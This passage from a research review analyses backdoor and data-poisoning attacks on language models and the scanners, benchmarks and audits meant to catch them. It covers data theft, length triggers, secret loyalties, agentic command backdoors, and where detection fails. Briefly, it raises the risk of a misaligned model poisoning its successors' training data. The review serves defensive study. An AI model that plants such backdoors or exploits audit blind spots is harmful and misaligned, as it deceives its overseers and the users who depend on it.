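How well this approach works also depends on the kind of data. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that it recovered none of the passwords and similar secrets in their tests, while a different attack they developed recovered more than 98%.

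### Defences and their effect on usefulness

General tests did not reveal the backdoor before the victim fine-tuned the model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.3% on the knowledge test MMLU with and without the backdoor, and it did slightly better with the backdoor on an instruction-following test. Asking the model directly for its training data exposed one version of the backdoor but not another. Fine-tuning for longer made the leak worse, because the model memorised more of the private data.

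Zhang and colleagues also tried differential privacy, which limits each example's influence and adds random noise during training. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

| Training method | Average match ratio | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.9% | 14.0% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Differential privacy, loosest setting | 1.3% | 4.6% |

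Differential privacy almost stopped the theft, but it increased training time and memory use by about half. Even the loosest setting reduced the model's accuracy by two thirds, so a company that needed the model for mathematics would have had little reason to use this defence. The accuracy was low to begin with, and this was only one model on one task, so the loss might be smaller elsewhere.

The most promising defence comes from an appendix that presents the result only as an explanation of the attack. Fine-tuning software can train a model to predict both the user's queries and the answers, or only the answers. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict only the answers, its average match ratio fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% for a model without the backdoor. They did not report how this affected the model's usefulness. The Penn State researchers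 trained their summarisation models on the answers alone, so at least some useful fine-tuning can be done this way. The model still learns the answers, so this does not protect private information in them.

### Measuring cost and leakage in a safety test

Under the NIST classification, the response-length attack harms availability by using up money and computing time, while the theft of fine-tuning data harms confidentiality. A tester can look for the response-length attack by comparing the number of tokens in a model's answers with the number in a clean model's answers to the same requests. This is easy to automate, but it reveals the backdoor only if some of the requests contain the trigger.

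Testing for data theft takes more work, because a newly downloaded model has no private data to leak. The tester has to fine-tune the model on harmless data, as a victim would, and then try to recover that data. Some leakage is normal, so the tester also has to repeat the test on a clean model for comparison. Even then, a tester who does not know how to activate the backdoor could miss it.

A model can score better on an ordinary safety test while still leaking its fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues added 1,000 examples of refusals to the victim's fine-tuning data and then tested the models with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The share of requests that succeeded fell from 82% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 74% to 29% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But the average match ratio, which measures the leak, rose from 29.8% to 33.9% for Qwen and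 fell only from 43.3% to 39.8% for Llama.

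## Which objectives backdoor scanners and benchmarks cover

A defence against backdoors may work on only some objectives, just as the extra refusal training did little to prevent leaks. A published detection rate applies only to the objectives that the researchers planted in their test models, usually just a few.

### Why triggers are hard to find in language models

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began TrojAI, a multi-year programme on backdoors. The programme focused on inspecting finished models because organisations often use models whose training they never saw. Work on language models became possible only after Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models in 2023.

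In the programme's January 2026 final report, Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to detect a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It needs much more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

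Language models make trigger inversion difficult because they accept so many possible inputs. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the trigger is $n$ tokens long, the number of possible triggers is $V^n$. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, and a trigger of five tokens,

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

A trigger can also be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, in which case there may be no fixed string to find. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's language models. They also found that a method developed for images often failed on text, and that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model remains unsolved.

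Models can learn trigger-like shortcuts that nobody planted, such as always associating cows with grass. This complicates any search for triggers, because an input that changes a model's behaviour in a strange way is not proof of an attack.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a Microsoft scanner that avoids most of the search for a backdoor's trigger. They found that poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well and will repeat them if prompted in the right way, so the defender can look for the trigger in the model's output instead of trying every possible string.

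The scanner needs the model's files, because it reads the model's attention weights and token probabilities. It doesn't need the training data, a clean version of the model, knowledge of the trigger or further training.

The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, to get varied outputs. In the test models, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the objective. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.

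Next, it adds each candidate string $x$ to a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates a score, which in simplified form is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the terms. $A$ is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, which tends to be low for a real trigger because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the surrounding text. $H$ is the entropy, or randomness, of the output, which falls when the backdoor forces a particular response. $D$ is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which also falls. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

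Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes what the model does. To detect a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions and measures whether the answers become alike. To detect insecure code, it runs the model's code through an automatic security check and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated it about half the time.

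Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the attacker's intended behaviour. This is largely true of the search for candidate triggers, although the team weighted the three parts of the score differently for its two objectives. It is less true of the last step, which uses a separate test for each objective. The team suggests that others could write tests for more behaviours, but until someone does, the scanner could recover the correct trigger for another objective and still fail to flag the model.

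### Detection results

The team tested 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, along with 13 clean ones.

| Objective | Poisoned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a fixed hostile phrase | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Writing insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |

The 41 models that repeated a phrase all had the same trigger and output. They differed in the original model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed, so the result is good evidence that the scanner can handle those differences, but it covers only one objective. The six models that wrote insecure code also shared a single trigger.

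In one of the five detections of insecure code, the string the scanner found did not resemble the real trigger, though it more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. This detection is weaker evidence than the other four, because an odd string might also make a clean model write worse code. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked other strings above it.

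In the fixed-phrase test, the scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true false alarm rate were 20%, the chance of seeing none in 13 models would still be $0.8^{13}$, or about 5%. At a 20% rate, the scanner would raise about 2,000 false alarms on a public repository with 10,000 clean models.

The team also ran two earlier detectors on some of the same models. BAIT works only for fixed outputs, and ICLScan has to be given the behaviour to look for. Both had lower detection rates than the new scanner, and lower than their developers had reported. Detection rates can evidently fall when someone other than the developer chooses the test models, so the rate for Microsoft's scanner may fall too.

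### Backdoors the scanner may miss

Microsoft says in its announcement of the research that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. Open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code in many different programs, is harder to detect. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. It cannot examine models available only through an online service, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or other media.

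How the scanner scores candidates helps explain the preference for fixed responses, because entropy falls sharply when a model can give only one answer but much less when the backdoor makes some kinds of answer more common. Gibberish, the objective in the largest pretraining experiments, would probably raise entropy, and the answers would not resemble one another. The team did not test gibberish backdoors. It also planted all its backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, so the results do not cover backdoors that come from web text.

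*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a different kind of trigger, a combination of topic and tone. The model misbehaved when a user sounded obsessed with a certain series of novels. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the misbehavior. The paper did not test the full scanner, but the scanner looks for strings that recur across 510 outputs, and at that rate only about one of them would be relevant.

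An opinion that is always active, like those in the main Phantom Transfer experiments, has no trigger to reconstruct.

### BackdoorLLM's routes and target behaviours

The benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) lists seven target behaviours: wrong sentiment labels, changed sentiment, forced refusal, jailbreaking (answering harmful requests), toxic text, biased text and faulty mathematical reasoning. It also lists four attack routes and reports more than 200 experiments covering eight attack methods.

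| Route | Target behaviours tested |
|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Wrong sentiment labels, changed sentiment, forced refusal, jailbreaking |
| Edited weights | Wrong sentiment labels, changed sentiment |
| Altered activations inside the model | Jailbreaking, toxic text, biased text |
| Misleading examples of reasoning in the prompt | Faulty mathematical reasoning |

The benchmark includes four attack routes and seven target behaviours, and its experiments cover ten of the 28 possible combinations. Two of the routes, misleading examples in the prompt and steering a trained model's activations, do not involve tampering with training. The benchmark therefore tests only four of the seven behaviours as attacks on training data or weights. It has no tests for insecure code, harmful use of tools, data theft, longer answers, faults on long inputs or secret loyalties.

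Some of the high success rates are also only slightly higher than the original model's. With a trigger present, the poisoned versions of Mistral-7B answered 89% of harmful requests on average, while the original model already answered about 84%.

Li and colleagues tested seven defences, but only against data poisoning for forced refusal and jailbreaking, and only on one model with 7 billion parameters. One defence, in which a language model judges whether a prompt contains a trigger, struggled to detect the refusal backdoors. The table gives attack success rates against the other six, averaged across five attack methods.

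| Defence | Forced refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Further fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantization (storing weights less precisely) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning (removing parts of the network) | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing how the model selects tokens | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW (training for internal consistency) | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen (intervening as the model writes) | 0.1% | 42.2% |

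The benchmark's table of defences gives the undefended jailbreaking rate as 96.1%. That appears to be a mistake, because the five figures behind it are identical to those given elsewhere for wrong sentiment labels. This report instead uses 84.2%, the average of the jailbreaking results for the same model. Against that baseline, five of the six defences had almost no effect on jailbreaking, whereas the published figure makes each of them appear to reduce the rate by at least 10 points.

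CleanGen did better than its 42.2% suggests. The poisoned models answered about 34% of harmful requests even without a trigger, and CleanGen removed 42 of the roughly 50 percentage points that the trigger added.

CROW nearly eliminated backdoors that forced refusals but did nothing about jailbreaking, on the same model and against the same five attack methods. Testing it only on forced refusal could have suggested that it nearly eliminated backdoors in general.

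### Whether a defender must know the objective

*ToxScreen* contains roughly 800 poisoned models, covering four objectives and different kinds of trigger. It compares itself with five earlier benchmarks by the number of behaviours each tests in open-ended writing. It lists four for itself and three for BackdoorLLM, the most of the earlier five. However, one of *ToxScreen*'s four is misclassification, where the model writes a single word, so by its own standard both benchmarks seem to have three.

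In the *ToxScreen* benchmark, the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built it, argue that defence is impossible without knowing the objective. They point out that models contain countless harmless patterns that work like backdoors. For example, an instruction to answer in Spanish changes the output dramatically. A defender who didn't know the objective would have to investigate every such pattern. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears.

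Microsoft's results count against the claim about traces, since the scanner recovered triggers from memorised text without any information about what the triggers did. The argument about harmless patterns is stronger, because a scanner can find a string that changes a model's behaviour, but somebody still has to decide whether the change is malicious.

Recovering the trigger was difficult even when the objective was known. The simplest method in *ToxScreen* added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to a set of prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17, but the researchers had put it on the list of tokens to test. A defender could find a one-token trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary, but there are too many possible phrases to search for longer triggers this way.

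Many other strings also produced the behaviour. In one test of a 4-billion-parameter model, the real trigger ranked 345th. In another, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of the random strings made the model label harmful prompts as safe. Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt to bring out the behaviour produced general jailbreaks but never the trigger. In an earlier set of tests, Hughes and colleagues recovered the trigger 42% of the time by also measuring how strongly each string interfered with the weights involved in refusal.

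Searching through tokens will not reveal the attack on a famous person unless the defender already suspects that person. Another backdoor, trained on various names for one politician, also responded to other politicians' names in up to 97% of cases, so a search could reveal that the trigger involved politicians but not which one the attacker chose. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known behaviour to a trigger defined by its meaning. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

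*ToxScreen* also suggests monitoring scores on a standard truthfulness test, where poisoned models differed from clean ones by up to 10 percentage points. Models trained to stop refusing scored lower, and those trained to express negative sentiment scored higher. These differences could be an easy-to-check warning sign, but they were measured against a clean model with otherwise identical fine-tuning, which the benchmark's defender does not have.

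### Switching a backdoor off

Defenders who know that a model contains a backdoor may try to repair it. *ToxScreen* tested pruning, on the theory that a backdoor occupies a small part of the network while general ability is spread widely. Removing half the attention heads cut the anti-refusal backdoor's success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another type of layer cut it to 7%. The sentiment backdoor's success rate fell from 46% to about 26%.

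Both treatments also damaged the models. On MMLU, the sentiment models' average fell from 58% to about 44%. The test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and the share of real ability lost was

$$\frac{58-44}{58-25} \approx 0.42$$

Pruning weakened the sentiment backdoor by about 43%, roughly as much as it reduced the model's ability. It weakened the anti-refusal backdoor by between half and two thirds, with a similar loss of ability. When pruning removed 90% of the network, the sentiment backdoor's success rate rose to between 61 and 81%, although the models then scored no better than chance on MMLU.

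These results support the idea that the best repair depends on the objective, but the objective is not the only factor. In BackdoorLLM, pruning did not reduce jailbreaking, which is essentially the same objective as anti-refusal. The two benchmarks used different models and pruned them differently.

Another approach is to alter a model's activations while it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a harmless backdoor that makes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. It separated the activations into features, patterns that each tend to represent one thing. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing some other features could stop the switch, and activating some could cause it without the trigger.

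A good detector doesn't necessarily show where to intervene. The method in *LLM Forensics* also depends on knowing the trigger, because the researchers found the features by comparing prompts with and without it. They expect the division between detecting the trigger and producing the response to carry over to other backdoors, but they tested only language switching.

Checking that the attacker's exact output has gone is not enough to show that a backdoor has been repaired. Suppose a backdoor makes a model refuse with a set sentence. After an attempted repair, the model uses that sentence in 5 of 100 triggered conversations, refuses in other words in 60, and helps in 35. Searching for the sentence would give an attack success rate of 5%, although the model still refuses in 65 of the 100 conversations.

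Common checks on a model's general quality could miss this too. BackdoorLLM reports perplexity, but a polite refusal is fluent and could score well. MMLU is multiple choice, so a good score does not guarantee that the model can still write a useful answer.

### Objectives missing from the tests

The table compares the objectives in the scanner's tests and the two benchmarks. "Attack only" means the researchers planted the behaviour but did not test a defence against it.

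| Objective | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *ToxScreen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase or forced refusal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answering harmful requests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Insecure code | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong labels | No | Attack only | Yes |
| Changed sentiment when triggered | No | Attack only | Yes |
| Opinion that is always active | No | No | No |
| Secret loyalty | No | No | No |
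| Harmful commands from an agent | No | No | No |
| Faults on long inputs | No | No | No |
| Longer, costlier answers | No | No | No |
| Theft of fine-tuning data | No | No | No |

Researchers have separately tested defences against several of the missing objectives, including the audits for hidden loyalty and the filters for covertly slanted data. But those tests used different models and measures, so their results cannot go directly into the empty rows.

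Two of the gaps look easier to close than the rest. Microsoft's scanner did best on backdoors with fixed outputs, so an agent backdoor that always writes the same command would be a sensible next test. To detect backdoors that make answers longer, the scanner would need a new final step that counts tokens.

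## What untested objectives mean for a claim of safety

Some published studies of attacks on the training pipeline test an attack without trying any defence. Others try defences but don't check whether the attack survives later training.

In the table, "not tested" means the study reports no such test. "Zhang and colleagues" refers to two different teams, one that studied pretraining and one that studied data theft. Graf and colleagues ran the page-rewriting tests in the first four rows.

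| Effect and study | Route | Activation | What counts as success | After later training | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, Zhang and colleagues | Web text | Trigger phrase | Reply has very high perplexity | Survived, in up to 100% of replies | Page rewriting removed almost all the poison |
| Revealing the prompt, Zhang and colleagues | Web text | Trigger phrase | Share of the prompt repeated, best of ten replies | Survived | Page rewriting removed almost all the poison |
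| Answering harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues | Web text | Trigger phrase | Classifier marks the reply unsafe | Negative result: no measurable increase | Page rewriting removed most triggers |
| Changed beliefs, Zhang and colleagues | Web text | None | Attacker's answer is more probable | Survived as a tilt | Page rewriting removed about a third of the poison |
| Running an attacker's command, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Web text | Ordinary text or a rare string | Command appears at least once in 32 attempts | Survived, at 92.7% and 10.5% | Not tested |
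| Adding chosen content, Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuning data | Kind of task | Chosen content appears | Not tested | One change to training, in a side experiment |
| Favouring a person, country or religion, Draganov and colleagues | Fine-tuning data | None in the main version | Model names the target as its favourite | Not tested | Eleven treatments of the data, none reliable; audits gave mixed results |
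| Loyalty to a politician, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* | Fine-tuning data | The right politician and the right kind of user | Judge sees the model encourage the user | Not tested | Questioning mostly failed; data inspection helped; inspection of the model's internals not tested |
| Choosing the wrong news topic, Wen and colleagues | Fine-tuning data | Input length | Model picks the attacker's topic | Not tested | Three, none reliable |
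| Revealing the system prompt, Wen and colleagues | Fine-tuning data | Input length | Exact system prompt appears | Fell to about 40% | Not tested |
| Longer answers, *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* | Fine-tuning data | A phrase or an ordinary wording | Ratio of answer lengths | Not tested | Detector and repair, both mostly successful |
| Theft of fine-tuning data, Zhang and colleagues | Published model file | The thief's later request | Private queries reproduced exactly | Survived the victim's fine-tuning | Direct questioning and added noise, neither sufficient |

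### Missing tests and negative results

The safety bypass is the only attack in the table with a negative result after later training, and the models had not reliably learned that behaviour even before that training. The five attacks marked "not tested" in the same column might disappear after a little clean training or survive all of it.

A negative result limits how common a missed problem can be. The poisoned agents never wrote the attacker's command on 300 standard requests, so the true rate on such requests is probably below 1% (since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). Without a test, any rate from 0 to 100% remains possible.

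How to interpret a result of zero also depends on what was counted. Zero successful attacks is reassuring, but zero detections in an audit is alarming if the behaviour was present, as it was in the loyalty study.

The two rows from Wen and colleagues show how a study can look more complete than it is. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of later training only on the backdoor that reveals the system prompt, and tested defences only on the one that misclassifies news. One of those defences was BAIT, a scanner that searches for outputs with an unusually strong link to some hidden condition. It flagged no models, backdoored or clean. But the backdoor's output was one of four ordinary topic labels, which a clean model also produces about a quarter of the time. The prompt-revealing backdoor begins its reply with a fixed phrase, which BAIT might find more easily, though the published results don't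 settle this.

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* has a similar gap. Its detector flagged nearly all the models whose backdoor was triggered by an ordinary way of asking for a short summary, but its repair results cover only the two triggers that an attacker adds to the request. A repair would be most useful for the ordinary wording, because that is the trigger an innocent user is most likely to use. The researchers note that their method could also search for backdoors that make answers too short, but they concentrate on the kind that raises costs.

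### Why the success rates have no common scale

Fendley and colleagues found few standard measures that apply across different tasks and fields, so ranking the attacks in the table by their best-known figures could be misleading. Such a ranking would put the agent backdoor first at 92.7%, followed by data theft at 76.3%, political loyalty at about 70% and the changed opinion at 51%.

That order depends on how each team counted. The agent had 32 attempts at each request. With a single attempt, its rate was 50.9%, which would move it from first place to a tie for last. The data theft figure is the share of private queries that the model reproduced at least once across many responses.

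The loyalty study counted a whole conversation as a success if any of the model's replies showed the behaviour. Suppose a conversation has four replies and each has an independent 26% chance of showing it. The success rate per conversation is then

$$1-(1-0.26)^4 \approx 0.70$$

so 26% and 70% can describe the same model. The judge in that study also made some mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and in the other five it saw loyalty where the human did not, so the reported rates are probably a little too high.

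The length attack makes summaries about seven times as long. To turn that into a percentage of this kind, someone would have to decide how much extra length counts as a success.

Even a common measure of success would not rank the attacks by danger. A rough estimate of expected harm is

$$\text{harm} = f \times s \times h$$

where $f$ is how often the activating condition occurs in real use, $s$ is the success rate when it does, and $h$ is the damage from one success. The studies mostly measured $s$. An agent that runs a destructive command 10.5% of the time could do far more damage than a chatbot that always produces gibberish, since anyone can see that gibberish is wrong and stop using it.

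### One objective tested sixteen ways

A single success rate can also mislead about the objective it measures. In *PoisonForge*, published in May 2026, Sun and colleagues tested 16 versions of an attack that makes a model slip chosen content into its writing. They ran each version on 12 models, with the task of writing a poem from a title. The versions differed in the kind of content, whether the model had to use one exact term or anything from a category, and how often the content appeared. The table gives results for five of the models.

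| Model | Average success over 16 versions | Most successful version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 33.7% | 84.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.4% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 46.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen-2-14B | 52.2% | 90.5% |

Gemma-2-2B looks more vulnerable than Qwen-3-4B when judged by the average, but less vulnerable when judged by the worst case. In 11 of the 12 models, at least one version succeeded more than 70% of the time.

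The choice of content alone could make the attack look strong or weak. One version of the attack succeeded an average of 77.9% of the time across the 12 models when the content was a year, but 12.7% when it was a person's name. A developer who tested only the name might have concluded that its models largely resisted this kind of attack. The task also affected the average success rate, which was only 22.0% on one story-writing task and 12.3% on another.

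The highest of 16 results is always partly due to luck. But when the team repeated the experiment on three models with different samples of data, the standard deviation was below 7 percentage points. The gap between a model's average and its worst case was 31 to 51 points, so luck can't explain most of the gap.

Testers would need fewer experiments if they could predict the results for versions they hadn't tried. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a version would have high, medium or low success. It was right 71.2% of the time on models outside its training data, but only 47.9% and 37.8% on the two other writing tasks. Accuracy on those tasks rose to 74.7% and 82.6% when they trained it on two tasks instead of one and gave it the average length of each task's input. This is promising, but it's hard to know how far to trust the classifier on other tasks when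 the results come from only three.

Sun and colleagues conclude that testing only one configuration may understate a model's vulnerability. This matters most when the attacker can try several configurations in private and use only the best. An average over configurations better estimates the risk from an attacker who picks one blindly, but such an attacker seems less likely.

The study leaves defences to future work, but its side experiment suggests a possible conflict between defending against one attack objective and defending against another. In three models, training on both the user's request and the answer, instead of the answer alone, reduced the attack's average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%. But Zhang and colleagues found that data theft fell when they trained on the answers alone. A developer who tested for only one of these attacks could therefore choose the setting that leaves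 the model more exposed to the other. The two teams used different models and data, so the conflict still needs to be tested on the same model.

### Attacks that remove data

All the data poisoning in the table works by adding or changing text, which is typical of the field. In their review, Fendley and colleagues describe poisoning by deletion as understudied and recommend research on removing content from within an example and on removing whole examples from the training set.

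Suppose an employee removed every critical review of one brand of hiking boots from a dataset. The remaining reviews would all be genuine, so a filter that reads documents one at a time would have nothing to flag. It is not known whether a model trained on the dataset would favour the brand.

Some of the usual measures don't fit an attack that only deletes training data. The poison rate, for example, would be zero however much is missing, because the attacker adds no data. Outsiders who publish web pages generally can't remove other people's pages, so the threat comes mainly from insiders and intruders. The most direct check would be to compare the training set with a trustworthy record of what the developer originally collected.

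### A worked example with two objectives

In a hypothetical example, attackers have compromised 1% of models, half with objective A and half with objective B. An audit catches 90% of the models with objective A and none of those with objective B, and it never flags a clean model.

Among 10,000 models, 100 are compromised, 50 with each objective. The audit catches 45 of the first kind and misses the other five, along with all 50 of the second kind. That leaves 55 compromised models among the 9,955 that pass:

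$$\frac{55}{9{,}955} \approx 0.55\%$$

A buyer who picks a model that passed the audit reduces the risk from 1% to about 0.55%, even though the audit's developer can truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate.

| Share of A caught | Share of B caught | Compromised models that pass | Risk after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | No audit | 100 of 10,000 | 1.00% |
| 90% | 0% | 55 of 9,955 | 0.55% |
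| 100% | 0% | 50 of 9,950 | 0.50% |
| 90% | 10% | 50 of 9,950 | 0.50% |
| 90% | 90% | 10 of 9,910 | 0.10% |

Making the audit perfect for objective A helps no more than catching one in ten of the models with objective B. A team that already detects one objective well will usually reduce the risk more by starting work on another that is about as likely.

That condition is hard to check, because nobody knows how often attackers choose each objective. If 90% of the compromised models had objective A, the original audit would reduce the risk to about 0.19%. If only 10% did, the risk would still be 0.91%. Attackers who learn that the audit covers only objective A could also switch to B, and if they all did, the risk after passing would go back to 1%.

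Assuming no false alarms is also generous. With false alarms, some clean models would fail, and the developer would have to investigate them or stop using them.

### Broader tests or better records

The example and the work on length triggers both support testing more objectives. Wen and colleagues argue that existing defences miss length triggers because nobody designed those defences to detect them. They recommend adding length and other properties of an input's layout to the usual tests.

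Testing a wide range of objectives is feasible for attacks through fine-tuning data. A programme that tested ten effects with five kinds of activation, using 16 versions of each combination, would take 800 training runs. Each run in *PoisonForge* took about half an hour on one graphics processor, so 800 similar runs would take about 400 processor-hours. The same programme would not be feasible for attacks through pretraining data, because each trial would require training a new model from scratch.

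No list of attacks can be complete. Before anyone published a length trigger, a tester could have tried every published trigger and still missed it. A developer therefore also needs protection that works even when the attacker's aim is unknown. Banerjee and Aarne recommend four layers of defence: secure infrastructure, audits of the training data, audits of the model, and monitoring of the model in use. Secure infrastructure includes strict access controls and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Access controls that stop an intruder from changing the data work whether the intruder wants to plant a slogan or a secret loyalty.

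In the invented example, suppose such measures halved the number of compromised models before the audit began. The original audit, which catches only objective A, would leave a risk of about 0.28% instead of 0.55%. The benefit would apply equally to objectives nobody had thought of.

Access controls inside a company do nothing about text that strangers put on the public web, the only route the attacker needed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. That study warns that filters would have to catch nearly all the poison because the attack needs so little. Records can show who supplied a document but not what a model will learn from it. The poisoned responses in Phantom Transfer looked harmless and got past even a filter built with knowledge of the attack, so a complete record of them would not have raised suspicion. It would have helped investigators trace the supplier once an audit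 had found the slanted opinion.

Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend combining records of where data came from with checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model. This seems the best reading of the evidence. No list of attack objectives is complete, which is a good reason to invest in records and access controls but not to test fewer objectives. Preventive measures also need testing, though their effect is harder to measure. Researchers can measure an audit's detection rate by planting backdoors, whereas a claim that access controls halve the number of attacks would be little more than a guess. Banerjee and Aarne judge all four layers seriously underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives will fix this. They want the government to fund research on these layers and publish voluntary security standards.

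Another reason to keep records is that training data nobody recorded may be impossible to reconstruct later, whereas a developer can run a new audit on an old model whenever someone invents one.

### How the defender's access changes the result

In a January 2026 research note that it calls rough, Forethought proposes contests in which a red team poisons a model and a blue team tries to detect the poisoning. The red team wins if the blue team misses the poisoning and the model then misbehaves in use. The contests would take place under three sets of conditions, which differ in how well the developer has secured its pipeline.

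| | Audits the trained model | Prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Suggested share of additional research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 40% |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No | About 55% |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No | About 5% |

The loyalty study suggests that the same loyal model could pass under Plan B and fail under Plan A. Under Plan B, the blue team has the model but no reliable record of its training data. If the team could only question the model and didn't know which politician to ask about, it would probably find nothing. Under Plan A, it could also read the training conversations. In the study, an inspector given 100 of these at random found between one and five poisoned ones.

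Under Plan C, even a perfect audit might provide little evidence about the product, because someone could replace the audited model with another before customers use it. Forethought suspects that such a swap was possible at the leading companies when it published the note. It devotes little research effort to Plan C because better detection methods can't solve the problem, which requires the developer to secure its systems.

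The proposed contest also varies what each side knows. The blue team starts with a fixed set of good current methods, and the red team looks for an attack that gets past them. If it succeeds, the researchers hold that attack fixed and let the blue team improve. If the blue team still can't win reliably, the researchers give it more access, such as the data records or the chance to test for a specific suspected goal, and note what it needed. The result would be a conditional claim, such as that an audit reliably finds a certain kind of loyalty if the auditor has the training data.

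The red team's knowledge matters just as much. An audit may catch attackers who have never seen it but miss an insider who can practice evading it. Forethought suggests that companies may need to share the details of their audits with only a few people, and that researchers should measure how much an attacker gains from seeing those details.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) is a precedent for this kind of contest. Researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Lamerton and Roger report that methods that examined the model's internals could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

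Forethought also suggested in its January 2026 note that audits from the outside could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger's audits mostly missed one, even when the auditor knew whom the model favoured. The loyalty they tested was much narrower than the kind that most worries Forethought, in which a model pursues its hidden goal all the time, so Forethought may still be right about that kind. But a developer could not safely rely on the prediction for secret loyalties in general.

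### What developers' risk reports cover

Some developers publish assessments of the risk from their own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is a very low, but not negligible, risk that misaligned actions by the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 will contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

This conclusion is about misalignment, meaning aims that a model might have acquired without anyone planting them. The report's summary does not list any attacks on training that Anthropic tested. Since then, Anthropic's assessments have also covered whether a misaligned model might poison its successors' training data. The attacker in that scenario is the model, so studying it does not establish whether a person has already poisoned the model under assessment.

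Treutlein and colleagues are more specific. They name the objective they tested, sabotage of Anthropic, and limit their conclusion to models that are not trying to hide it. A reader can use a table like the one above to see what that result leaves out. A company choosing a model for long customer conversations might want to know whether anyone has checked it for a backdoor that leaks the conversation once it reaches a certain length, but neither assessment was designed to check for this.
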